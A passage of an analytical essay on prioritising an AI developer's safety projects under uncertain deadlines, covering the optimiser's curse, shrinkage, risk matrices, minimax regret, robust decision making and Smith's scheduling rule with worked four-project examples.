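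This makes equal weights a sensible default, but the 20 data sets don't show whether Clymer chose the right scales. Every mistake in those data sets also counts the same, such as a wrong guess about any pair of high schools. But a developer that wrongly delays protecting its model weights may lose far more than one that wrongly delays a small repair, so a rule that is right more often could still do more harm.

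### Dividing money equally

Investment research is a harder test because it measures gains and losses. Under standard portfolio theory, an investor estimates each asset's expected return, its risk and how it moves with the others, then calculates the best mix. The simple alternative, the 1/N rule, is to put an equal share of the money into each of N assets.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 optimising models with splitting money equally between assets. They used seven data sets and tested each model on data it had not used for its estimates. None consistently beat equal division on the Sharpe ratio (return above a safe investment per unit of risk) or their other measures. They concluded that errors in the estimates more than cancelled the gain from optimising. With figures typical of the American stock market, the standard model would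 need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. With 25 assets, an optimiser has to estimate 25 returns, 25 variances and 300 relationships between pairs, while equal division requires no estimates.

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argued that equal division (the 1/N rule) had looked good only because the studies estimated future returns from short recent samples, which often gave implausible numbers. Optimised portfolios usually did better than equal division when the estimates came from longer samples or even very simple assumptions. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated the case under the same title, objecting that the 1/N rule treats all information about returns and risks as worthless. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimisation*, found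 that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. More strategies than in the original study beat equal division in some data sets, but none beat it in all of them. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) proposes mixing optimised and equal weights. Favouring equal weights helps most over short horizons, where the estimates are noisiest, and optimised weights become more competitive over longer ones.

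Both sides could be right about their own cases, since the outcome depends on how good the forecasts are. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that equal division can beat the *estimated* best portfolio while remaining far from the *true* best one. An investor who divides equally loses the benefit of any useful information they have.

Safety work also differs from shares because a half-finished security project may protect nothing, while half a share portfolio still earns half the return. Splitting a single team's time evenly only causes delay, as with the two jobs in the first section. With the four projects, A would be ready in month 8 instead of month 2, and C no sooner than month 35. Equal division makes more sense for a budget spread over many teams, where no team has to switch between jobs and more work in each field would still be useful.

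### The optimiser's curse

Even if a company's estimates are right on average, it will probably overestimate the value of a project it chose for having the highest estimate. Suppose ten projects are each worth 10, and the company's estimates miss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates is very likely to be above 10.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed (a bell curve), the higher of two estimates is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. This rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The best-looking of the ten projects would therefore seem to be worth about 10 + 1.54 × 2 = 13.1.

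Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the average error can never be negative, however the true values differ. Write *V* for an estimate and *v* for a true value. Let *c* be the chosen project, the one with the highest estimate, and *b* the project that is truly best. Then

*V*(c) − *v*(c) ≥ *V*(c) − *v*(b) ≥ *V*(b) − *v*(b).

The first step holds because *b* has the highest true value, and the second because *c* has the highest estimate. The error on the right averages zero because true values, not estimates, determine which project is *b*. The error on the left must therefore average zero or more.

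The curse weakens as the options' true values grow further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported in 2006. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a simulation error in that paper. When three options have true values one standard deviation apart, picking the highest estimate selects the best option 73% of the time. The average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first reported.

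The disappointment that comes from choosing the top-ranked project is also smaller when the estimates share errors. If a company is too optimistic about its timeline and this inflates every project's value by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and choosing the top project adds no extra disappointment. But a timeline error often affects projects differently, because a late deadline helps a two-year project much more than a two-month repair.

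An inflated estimate need not lead to a bad choice, because the option with the highest estimate may well be the best one available, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same point in terms of regret, the gap between the value of the option chosen and the value of the best one. Regret depends on which option someone picks, not on how highly they rated it. However, an inflated estimate can still do damage later. If a developer's leaders overestimate how much a project will reduce a risk, they may train the next model sooner than they would have with an accurate estimate.

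Choosing the option with the highest estimated value works poorly when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. The true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half the programmes were "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with errors of 200. The speculative programmes were no better on average, but one of them had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and the evaluator was usually wrong to choose it. Always funding the grounded programme with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the programme with the highest estimate overall.

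### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected of such a project before assessing it. In the simplest case, with normally distributed values and errors, the corrected estimate is

α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior average,

where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²). Both spreads are standard deviations. The noisier the estimate, the further this moves it towards the prior average, which is why statisticians call it shrinkage.

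In titotal's simulation, the weight α on a project's estimate is 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 for grounded programmes and 1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2 for speculative ones. A grounded safety project, such as repairing a known fault, might have an estimate of 10, and a speculative one, such as defending against an attack that nobody has yet seen, might have an estimate of 14. If the prior average is 5, the repair is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 after shrinkage and the defence is worth 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.8, so the repair now ranks above the defence.

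Correcting the estimates with a prior removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right. A corrected estimate is the average true value of all projects that would have produced the same evidence. That evidence also determines which project has the highest corrected estimate, so on average the chosen project will be worth as much as the company expects. In titotal's simulations, the corrected estimates were too high as often as they were too low, and choosing by them beat every other strategy tried.

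The corrected estimates are themselves expected values, so a company that shrinks its estimates properly is still maximising expected value. The optimiser's curse is an argument only against taking raw estimates at face value.

Shrinkage does not automatically favour present-day repairs over preparation for later models, because α depends on the ratio between the spread of true values and the spread of errors. Some preparation projects may be almost worthless while others prevent a catastrophe. If their true values have a spread of 400 and the errors a spread of 200, α is 0.8 again, and a high estimate deserves as much trust as one for a grounded project.

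The numbers needed for this correction are hard to find. Large technology companies run enough experiments to learn from their own record, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of the correction, developed at Meta, that depends less on choosing the right prior. An AI developer has no comparable record of how much risk its past safety projects averted. According to titotal, even GiveWell, which evaluates charities in great detail, makes no explicit correction for the winner's curse, partly because of such difficulties. GiveWell does discount some doubtful evidence, for example by multiplying the main estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because that estimate rests mostly on follow-ups to a single experiment.

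If a company has no confidence at all in its estimates of how projects differ, the shrinkage factor α is 0 and every project gets the same value. The simple rules of equal weights in tallying and equal shares in investing are the same kind of extreme case. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* cites a proof that, as an investor's doubt about the estimates grows without limit, the most robust portfolio approaches equal division. So when someone knows very little, a careful calculation can lead to the same choice as a rule of thumb.

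### Does this apply to a frontier AI developer?

The philosopher John Broome, by contrast, advises keeping to expected value because it has sound foundations. In a passage from his 2012 book on climate ethics that Thorstad and Mogensen quote, his advice is to "do your best with probabilities and values." On this view, someone with poor estimates should improve them and keep using expected value.

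Thorstad and Mogensen object that maximising expected value makes some decisions depend on differences nobody can judge. If getting up early had a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe and sleeping in had a 10⁻¹⁴ chance, sleeping in would have the higher expected value, but no one can tell such probabilities apart. This objection hardly applies to a developer, because the probabilities that matter to its decisions are much larger. For example, Erdil gives a 20% chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives 50% or more, and anyone can understand that difference.

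The disagreement can still change the order. Suppose a preparation project is worth 10 if such AI arrives before 2029 and nothing otherwise, while a repair is worth 3 in either case. If the chance of arrival before 2029 is 20%, the preparation has an expected value of 2, so the repair comes first. At 50%, the preparation has an expected value of 5 and comes first. The two are equal at 30%, so the company's leaders can use expected value without settling on an exact probability, as long as they can decide whether the chance is above or below 30%.

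Broome's advice also assumes that people who do their best with the numbers will do reasonably well. Karlan (2021), in *Reasoning with heuristics*, points out that no one carries out an ideal method perfectly, so people have to compare a simple rule with the ideal method as they would actually carry it out, including their confusion and mistakes. By that standard simple rules often do better, although Karlan notes that some well-known successes are doubtful. For example, two attempts to replicate a finding that people could beat professional investors by picking companies they recognised failed.

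Thorstad and Mogensen don't extend their defence of simple rules to every decision. They write that large-scale decisions about the long-term future "should be difficult and demanding". Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather substantial evidence, compare many options and model the long-term consequences in detail. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide if possible, or make do with a rough model, and someone deciding whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence.

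A frontier developer's largest choices, such as whether to slow down the next model or commit its best security engineers to a two-year project, justify careful analysis instead of a rule of thumb, because a few analysts' salaries are tiny compared with what is at stake. The same company also makes hundreds of small choices, such as which of two faulty tests to fix first, and a rule of thumb is usually enough for those.

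The donor's one advantage over the developer is time. The donor can study the question for a year and still have a billion dollars to give, but a developer's deadline gets closer while it deliberates. The faster pace that METR estimated at Anthropic means a developer loses more with each month of analysis.

High stakes also don't reduce estimation error. Thorstad and Mogensen list several features that make detailed models unreliable: many variables, assumptions that the data don't settle, biased inputs, and no way to test the predictions. A model of how AI will develop and what safety work will achieve has all of these features. Thorstad and Mogensen nevertheless think that decision-makers with substantial resources can "probably" do better with detailed models. They base this judgment on examples, and nobody has tested it on choices like a developer's.

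For big choices, it is probably better to calculate with a few large factors, shrink the doubtful estimates, and check whether the answer changes across the range of estimates that informed people hold. Further study is worthwhile if the answer changes, but otherwise a simple rule will give the same answer sooner. Analysis is also easier to justify for longer projects. A month of it adds about 4% to the time that C takes and could prevent two years of wasted work, but it adds 50% to the two-month repair.

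## When do rules of thumb mislead, and how can they be checked?

A rule of thumb works well only in situations that suit it, an idea psychologists call ecological rationality. *Studies in Ecological Rationality* (Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, 2022) lists several features of a situation that matter besides the three conditions that favour tallying. These features include the number of options and how widely their outcomes vary.

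Even within a single problem, which method is better can depend on how much data is available. *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) compares two ways of working out where a burglar lived from the locations of 15 burglaries in Baltimore County. The simple method takes the average position of the burglaries. The elaborate one estimates the probability that the burglar lived at each spot on the map, assuming that burglars strike less often the farther they are from home. With all 15 burglaries, the elaborate method found the home almost exactly, while the simple one missed by about 1.5 km. But when Brighton sampled fewer than nine of the burglaries, the simple method was closer on average.

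*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway et al., 2022) used machine learning to find the best rule for each of 50 versions of a gambling game. Players chose among six gambles and paid a fee each time they uncovered a possible payoff. One good rule was to look only at payoffs under the most likely outcome and take the first gamble that was good enough. As the stakes rose, looking at the second most likely outcome too was more often worth the fee. The 2,368 human players adjusted their rules in much the same way, though they generally gathered too little information.

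Both studies relied on knowledge that a developer doesn't have. Brighton knew the burglar's address, and Krueger and colleagues had set the odds and payoffs themselves. The 20 data sets on which simple rules beat regression also had known answers. Nobody can compare many AI companies that ordered their safety work in different ways and see which ones avoided a catastrophe. Developers do have records of minor incidents and repairs, but a rule that works well for ordering repairs might work badly for ordering preparation for a catastrophe. The first catastrophe might also leave nobody able to learn from it.

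Circumstances can also change while a company is using a rule. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, so a rule that suited the company in 2024 may not suit it today. Clymer allowed for this by having his rules expire if AI research accelerates roughly threefold. Any developer can do the same by writing down the assumptions behind a rule and dropping the rule when one of them fails.

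Rules of thumb may be even less reliable against opponents. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Hertwig and colleagues quote, doubted that simple rules work against people who respond to them: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." A developer has rivals who react to its decisions, and some of its safety work involves catching models that hide things. Hertwig and colleagues think simple rules may do especially well against opponents, because opponents are so hard to predict. But their evidence comes from single-round games in which both sides move at once, while AI companies compete for years and watch one another closely.

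### Sorting risks into classes

Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with classes of likelihood along one side and severity along the other, where each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give a smaller risk the higher priority. If severe risks tend to be less likely than mild ones, following the matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

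Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the two-by-two matrix that Cox used to demonstrate this. A risk that is low on both scales has low priority, a risk that is high on both has high priority, and any other risk has medium priority. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, that "high" means above 0.5, and that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity. Here are four risks with invented numbers:

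| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Priority in the matrix | Likelihood × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives poor advice | 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| Criminals use a model for fraud | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| A model damages a customer's systems | 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
| A thief copies the model weights | 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

Both medium-priority risks are smaller than both low-priority ones, so the matrix gets all four comparisons between the classes wrong. Random guessing would get about two right. Other numbers on the same line give the same result, because a risk on the line is low on both scales only if its severity is between 0.25 and 0.5. The product is above 0.125 in that range and below 0.125 everywhere else on the line.

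Vatanpour and colleagues expect severe risks to be rarer in most fields that use these matrices, because people work hardest to prevent the worst harms. Severe risks are probably rarer in AI too, since models make small mistakes every day but have not yet caused a catastrophe.

They then tested a larger matrix on 12 infections that people in Canada could catch from donated blood. More severe infections were indeed much rarer, but the matrix still correctly ranked every medium-priority infection above every low-priority one. Its main fault was that the low class included risks that differed a thousandfold. It produced a wrong ranking only after the researchers added artificial data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

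A better-designed risk matrix can still mislead. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets Cox's conditions for consistency. That colouring gives the lowest priority to every risk in the lowest class of likelihood, however severe. If each scale is split into thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome (expected harm 0.30 × 1 = 0.30) ranks below a 35% chance of an outcome about a third as bad (0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12). Such a matrix is of little use to a developer worried about unlikely catastrophes. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the University of Cambridge, presents a design whose cells grow with the size of the risk. People who used it to compare risks got 11 of 18 questions right.

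Adding up points on Clymer's three scales has a similar weakness. A project that barely counts as good value gets the same one point as a project that is a hundred times better value. When projects differ this much, even a rough numerical estimate of their value is more useful than a category.

### Choosing a rule to fit the answer

A company can also pick the rule that favours what it already wanted to do. In the four-project example, a reasonable rule can put any of the projects first:

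- **A**, the repair, comes first if the team fixes faults in existing models before starting anything new.
- **B**, the methods for checking AI safety research, comes first if the team takes the first project that is good enough, as in the previous section's example.
- **C**, the protection of model weights, comes first if the team starts with the most valuable project.
- **D**, the misalignment study, comes first in Clymer's ranking.

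A manager who likes one of these projects can therefore find a rule to defend it, perhaps without noticing the bias. Commercial interests can create the same bias. Clymer's first rule tells a developer to let safety work slow its models by no more than about 5%, which a company with products to sell will find easy to accept. Clymer's reasons for the rule may be good, but a company's enthusiasm for it adds little evidence that it is right.

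One safeguard is to fix the rule, the scales and the conditions for abandoning the rule before anyone scores the projects. The scores can still be biased. Cox warned that two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk, because they have to judge for themselves which class it belongs in. A written threshold can also leave room for judgment. Anthropic had defined "dramatic acceleration" in advance, but the company and Cotra still disagreed about whether its progress met the definition. Because the definition was written down, outsiders could at least see what the two disagreed about.

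A company that never changes its rules will eventually follow a bad one. A reasonable compromise is to publish each change with the reason for it, as Anthropic does for its roadmap. Readers can then judge, for example, whether Anthropic had good reason to postpone its "moonshot" security projects.

Outside review helps if the reviewers see enough internal information. METR saw internal data at Anthropic, but the company's redactions kept the public from checking much of its reasoning. Reviewers of a company's priorities could also ask which other rules it considered and which projects those rules would have put first. If the company tried five rules and reported only one, its ranking deserves less trust.

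### Testing an order without an agreed probability

Suppose the deadline for the four projects is either 12 or 31 months away, and the company's leaders can't agree on how likely each is. The table compares three of the possible orders. Except in the first row, it leaves out projects that a team would finish too late for either deadline.

| Order | Value if the deadline is 12 months | Value if the deadline is 31 months |
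|---|---|---|
| D, B, A, C | 16 | 16 |
| C, B | 0 | 41 |
| B, C | 9 | 41 |

The leaders can drop C, B because B, C is better with the early deadline and equally good with the late one. To choose between the other two, they can find the probability at which the better choice changes. If *p* is the probability of the early, 12-month deadline, B, C has an expected value of 9*p* + 41(1 − *p*), or 41 − 32*p*. This equals the other option's value of 16 when *p* is 25/32, or about 78%. So a leader who puts *p* at 40% and one who puts it at 70% should both choose B, C.

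This is a simple sensitivity test, which changes an assumption to see whether the decision changes. It can also show which estimates deserve more work. With both deadlines equally likely, the value of C could fall from 32 to 14 before the order D, B, A, C did as well as B, C. But if C took 26 months instead of 24, the team would finish it in month 32, after even the late deadline, and the order B, C would yield only 9. The company should therefore spend its time checking how long C will take rather than debating its exact value.

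Sensitivity tests are most useful when different assumptions lead to the same decision. When the decisions differ, the tests offer no way to choose among them, as the economist Charles Manski points out in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019).

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret does prescribe an option in such cases. The decision-maker finds the largest regret each option could lead to, then picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the example, the best possible value is 16 with the early deadline and 41 with the late one.

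| Order | Regret at 12 months | Regret at 31 months | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, B, A, C | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| C, B | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| B, C | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The rule favours B, C, and none of the other 21 orders has a smaller worst regret. A rule based only on the worst outcome would favour D, B, A, C, because its worst outcome is worth 16 units rather than 9. That order would gain 7 units with the early deadline but lose 25 with the late one.

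In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) compared minimax regret with minimising the worst cost, using a simulation with three options, two equally likely scenarios and random costs. Minimax regret had a slightly lower average cost, 0.329 compared with 0.343. They note that planners have proposed minimax regret for flood defences and waste management, partly because it doesn't require probabilities.

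Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, traces the rule to a 1951 paper by Savage and explains that the rule assumes people can't assign any probabilities. Developers usually know more than that. If good evidence put the chance of the 12-month deadline at 90%, the order B, C would have an expected value of only 12.2, against 16 for D, B, A, C, yet minimax regret would still select B, C.

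Anderson and Zachary describe a compromise in which planners agree on a range of probabilities and prepare for the worst one in it. If the leaders agree only that the early deadline has a 20% to 60% chance, the expected regret is at most 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 for B, C and 25 × 0.8 = 20 for D, B, A, C, so they should choose B, C. If their range is 85% to 95%, the maximums are 6.65 and 3.75, so D, B, A, C is the better choice.

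A well-known objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a temporary agreement with rival companies that would occupy the whole team. It is worth 35 if the deadline is 12 months away, but nothing by month 31, because it has lapsed. The best possible value at 12 months is now 35, which raises the worst regret of B, C to 26. The worst regret of D, B, A, C remains 25, and the agreement's is 41. Minimax regret now favours D, B, A, C, although the original projects have not changed.

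This makes the method easy to manipulate. Anderson and Zachary warn about this for planners who choose between projects from competing firms, and a manager inside a company could manipulate a choice in the same way. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision methods, treats such problems as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret. Manski does not think the objection, which the statistician Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is a sound reason to dismiss the rule. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) accepts that a new option can change the choice between existing ones, but shows that this can happen only if the new option would be strictly the best in at least one scenario. A reviewer can therefore focus on such options and ask whether each is realistic.

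The list of scenarios matters just as much. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax regret often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. If the company adds a possible deadline of 24 months, the best order for that case starts with C and yields 32. The worst regret is now 16 for C, B; 23 for B, C; and 25 for D, B, A, C. The rule therefore selects C, B, which the leaders had sensibly dropped when they considered only two deadlines. Treating every month from 1 to 36 as a possible deadline also puts C first.

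### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making, a method that uses many more scenarios. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis "backward". Analysts start with a plan, rather than choosing one after predicting the future, and run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. They look for the conditions that make the plan fail, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again.

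RAND tested a Californian water agency's long-term plan in 200 possible futures, and the plan failed its cost goal in about 120 of them. Costs were too high only when three of the six uncertain factors occurred together: less rain, less of that rain reaching the groundwater, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. If the agency kept the same first steps but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and responded if it was, the plan failed in only about 30 futures. The agency adopted this approach with some extra early measures, which reduced the number to 25.

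The method can also expose an assumption that the answer depends on. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later did. Two government agencies calculated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the guarantee would save money under almost any other assumption about those payments.

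These examples come from the method's own developers, so they are likely to be among its successes. Robust decision making also needs a model that connects each plan to its results. RAND could build one for water supply, but nobody has a well-tested model of how much a safety project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends this family of methods for a rapidly changing world. A forum post, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, suggests applying them to AI by designing policies that do well across thousands of scenarios. A developer can still use the basic idea on a small scale, as long as it treats the results as consequences of its assumptions and not as forecasts.

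The company can ask what it would have to believe to prefer doing the four projects in the order B, C, D, A rather than D, B, A, C. The table gives the value of each order for every deadline.

| Deadline (months) | B, C, D, A | D, B, A, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6–8 | 9 | 5 |
| 9–10 | 9 | 14 |
| 11–29 | 9 | 16 |
| 30–32 | 41 | 16 |
| 33–34 | 46 | 16 |
| 35 or more | 48 | 48 |

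Starting with B and C is much better only if the deadline falls in months 30 to 34, just after the team finishes C. If the deadline falls in months 9 to 29, the other order is better by 5 or 7 units. Choosing 31 months as the late deadline therefore made starting with B and C look safer than it is.

The company can improve on both orders by making the plan adaptive, as the water agency did. Doing B before D makes no difference to the value at 12 or 31 months, so the team can start with B and leave the next decision until month 6. If it then knows that the deadline is month 12, it does D and A and gets 16. If it knows that the deadline is month 31, it does C and gets 41. Each is the best possible result for that deadline. A small drawback is that the team gets nothing if the deadline falls in months 3 to 5, when it could have finished D. Six months may not be enough to settle the question,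 but important news can arrive in that time, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did in November 2026.

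## In what order should projects be done when the deadline is unknown?

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how to order jobs, mostly for factories and computers, and they have an exact answer for some kinds of unknown deadline. Lenstra and Shmoys (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, count W. E. Smith's 1956 paper among the field's first publications. Smith's rule is to divide each job's value by its duration and do the jobs from the highest result to the lowest. In the running example, project A scores 2/2 = 1, B scores 9/6 = 1.5, C scores 32/24 ≈ 1.33 and D scores 5/3 ≈ 1.67, so the order is D, B, C, A.

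This order minimises the sum of each project's value multiplied by its finishing time. Suppose a project's value is the harm it stops each month once it is finished. Until the team finishes D, 5 units of harm occur every month, so finishing it in month 3 allows 15 units. For the whole order, the harm is 5 × 3 + 9 × 9 + 32 × 33 + 2 × 35 = 1,222 units. If the team did C first and the rest in the same order, the harm would be 1,270 units.

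The proof compares neighbouring projects. If A comes directly before C, swapping them delays A by 24 months, which loses 2 × 24 = 48, and brings C forward by 2 months, which gains 32 × 2 = 64. No other project moves, so the swap brings a net gain of 16. Any order that doesn't follow Smith's rule contains a neighbouring pair that is better swapped, and the team can keep swapping such pairs until none are left. Lenstra and Shmoys show that, for a large class of problems with a single machine or team, interrupting one job to work on another doesn't help.

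Smith's rule suits mitigation, because a fault in a model already in use does some harm every month until someone fixes it. It suits preparation less well, because protection against a future model may prevent no harm for two years and then prevent a great deal, provided it is ready by then.

### A deadline that could come in any month

The simplest way to model an unknown deadline is to assume it arrives at a constant rate *r* per month. If the deadline hasn't come yet, the chance that it comes in the next month is the same however long the company has waited. The probability that it hasn't come after *t* months is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/*r* months.

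If the deadline is 24 months away on average, it has a 39% chance of falling in the first year, an even chance of falling by month 17, and an 8% chance of falling after the fifth year.

As before, a project is worth its full value if the team finishes it in time and nothing otherwise. Consider two neighbouring projects, X with value *v* and duration *t*, and Y with value *w* and duration *u*. Everything before and after them stays where it is, so only these two matter. Measured from the moment the team starts the first of them, their expected values are:

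X first: v·e^(−rt) + w·e^(−r(t + u))

Y first: w·e^(−ru) + v·e^(−r(t + u))

X should go first if the upper line is larger. Moving the terms with *v* to one side and those with *w* to the other gives

v·e^(−rt)·(1 − e^(−ru)) > w·e^(−ru)·(1 − e^(−rt)).

Dividing both sides by the two brackets leaves X alone on the left and Y alone on the right:

v·e^(−rt) / (1 − e^(−rt)) > w·e^(−ru) / (1 − e^(−ru)).

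Each side is a score that depends on only one project. The numerator is the project's expected value if the team starts it now, and the denominator is the chance that the deadline arrives while the team is working on it. Multiplying both by e^(rt) simplifies the score to **v / (e^(rt) − 1)**. The best order runs from the highest score to the lowest, for the same reason as with Smith's rule.

The formula is old, and researchers in several fields found it independently. Lenstra and Shmoys give it for payments that lose value over time at an interest rate *r*, which is mathematically equivalent to a constant chance of being too late. In *The Unreliable Job Selection and Sequencing Problem*, Agnetis, Leus and colleagues (2025) study a machine that may break down permanently during any job. They credit the rule to papers from 1960 and 1969, and their version matches the formula above if the machine's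 chance of surviving a job is e^(−rt).

Here are both scores for the four projects, with an average deadline of 24 months (*r* = 1/24):

| Project | Months | Value | Value ÷ months | v / (e^(rt) − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repair the current model | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 23.0 |
| B: check safety research by AI | 6 | 9 | 1.50 | 31.7 |
| C: protect model weights | 24 | 32 | 1.33 | 18.6 |
| D: study misalignment | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 37.6 |

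The order is now D, B, A, C. The small repair (A) now comes before the security project (C) because it takes two months rather than 24, so the deadline is less likely to arrive before it is finished.

When a project is short compared with the average deadline, e^(rt) − 1 is almost exactly *rt*, and ranking by *v*/*rt* is the same as Smith's rule. The two rules therefore agree if the deadline is probably far off. In this example, they agree when the average deadline is more than about 40 months away. Between about 40 and 5.5 months, A moves ahead of C and the order is D, B, A, C. Below about 5.5 months, A also moves ahead of B. A company therefore doesn't need an exact forecast to use the formula. Leaders who expect an average of 10 months should choose the same order as leaders who expect 35.

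### What a wrong order costs

The expected value of an order is each project's value times the chance that the deadline comes after its finishing month. For D, B, A, C that is 5e^(−3/24) + 9e^(−9/24) + 2e^(−11/24) + 32e^(−35/24), or about 4.4 + 6.2 + 1.3 + 7.4 = 19.3. Three other orders do worse:

| Order | Expected value, average deadline 24 months |
|---|---|
| D, B, A, C | 19.3 |
| D, B, C, A | 19.2 |
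| B, C, D, A | 17.9 |
| C, D, B, A | 16.1 |

Using Smith's rule here instead of the correct formula reduces the total expected value by less than 1%. Starting with C reduces it by about 16%. C's own expected value rises from 7.4 to 11.8, but that of the other three projects together falls from 11.9 to 4.4 because they wait two years. The third order begins with B and C, as minimax regret recommended when the deadline was either 12 or 31 months away, and its loss is between those of the other two.

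The value of an order depends almost entirely on where C goes. The six orders that put C last are worth between 18.9 and 19.3, and the six that put it first are worth between 16.0 and 16.1. Deciding whether B or D should come first is not worth a week of a manager's time, but it is worth checking whether C, the two-year project, belongs at the front. With this deadline, C would have to be worth about 65 instead of 32 to go first. Smith's rule would put it first at any value above 40.

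Starting with a long project loses less value when the average deadline is later. With an average deadline of 60 months, the best order is worth 32.1 and the order that starts with C is worth 30.9.

Mistakes about how long a project will take also do limited damage. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (2026) considers projects that take between one and α times their predicted time. If one team follows Smith's rule using the predictions, the total harm from delay (the sum that Smith's rule minimises) is at most √α times the lowest possible. So if some projects take twice as long as planned and others are on time, the harm is at most about 41% above the minimum. In the worst case, all the predicted scores are tied and the team happens to do every late-running project first. The bound assumes steady monthly harm and doesn't cover projects that become worthless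 after a deadline.

All of this changes if the company knows the date. If the deadline is the end of month 24, the team should do only C, because C is worth 32 and the other three projects together are worth 16. With a deadline one month earlier, C is worthless and the team should do the other three.

In these cases, the company mainly has to choose which projects to fit into the time, and their order hardly matters. This choice is the knapsack problem, in which someone picks the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. Lenstra and Shmoys point out that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, although a company with 20 projects could solve its own case on a laptop.

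A deadline known to be 24 months away and an unknown one that averages 24 months therefore call for opposite plans. The unknown deadline has a 63% chance of arriving before C is ready. A developer that starts with the longest project because "we have about two years" is mistakenly treating the average as a fixed date.

### Where the formula breaks down

In practice, the risk that the deadline arrives in a given month isn't constant. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts, for example, imply that it is low this month and will be high next year. If AI then proved harder to build than those forecasters think, the monthly risk would probably fall again.

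Suppose the company is sure of 24 safe months, after which the deadline comes at a constant rate, on average 24 months later. The average time to the deadline is now 48 months. The formula for a constant rate with that average gives the order D, B, C, A, which is worth about 37.3. The best order starts with C and is worth 43.9, because C fits exactly into the safe period and delaying the short projects loses little value.

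No other scoring rule will solve this problem in general. *There Are No Undiscovered Priority Index Sequencing Rules* (Rothkopf and Smith, 1984) proved that ranking jobs by a score always gives the best order for only two kinds of loss from delay. One is the steady loss in Smith's rule, which is named after a different Smith (1956), and the other is the exponential loss that a constant rate produces.

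Recalculating the scores each month does not get round this. *Dynamic Recomputation Cannot Extend the Optimality-Range of Priority Indices* shows that it does not add to the kinds of cost for which scores give the best order. In the example, a manager who used each month's current risk would see a risk of zero for two years, follow Smith's rule, and end up with 37.3 again.

A computer can still find the best order if the company can say how likely each possible deadline is. The value of the remaining projects depends only on which ones the team has finished, because those determine how much time has passed. With 20 projects, there are about a million possible sets of finished projects, far fewer than the number of possible orders. A computer can work through these sets easily, so the hard part is agreeing on the probabilities.

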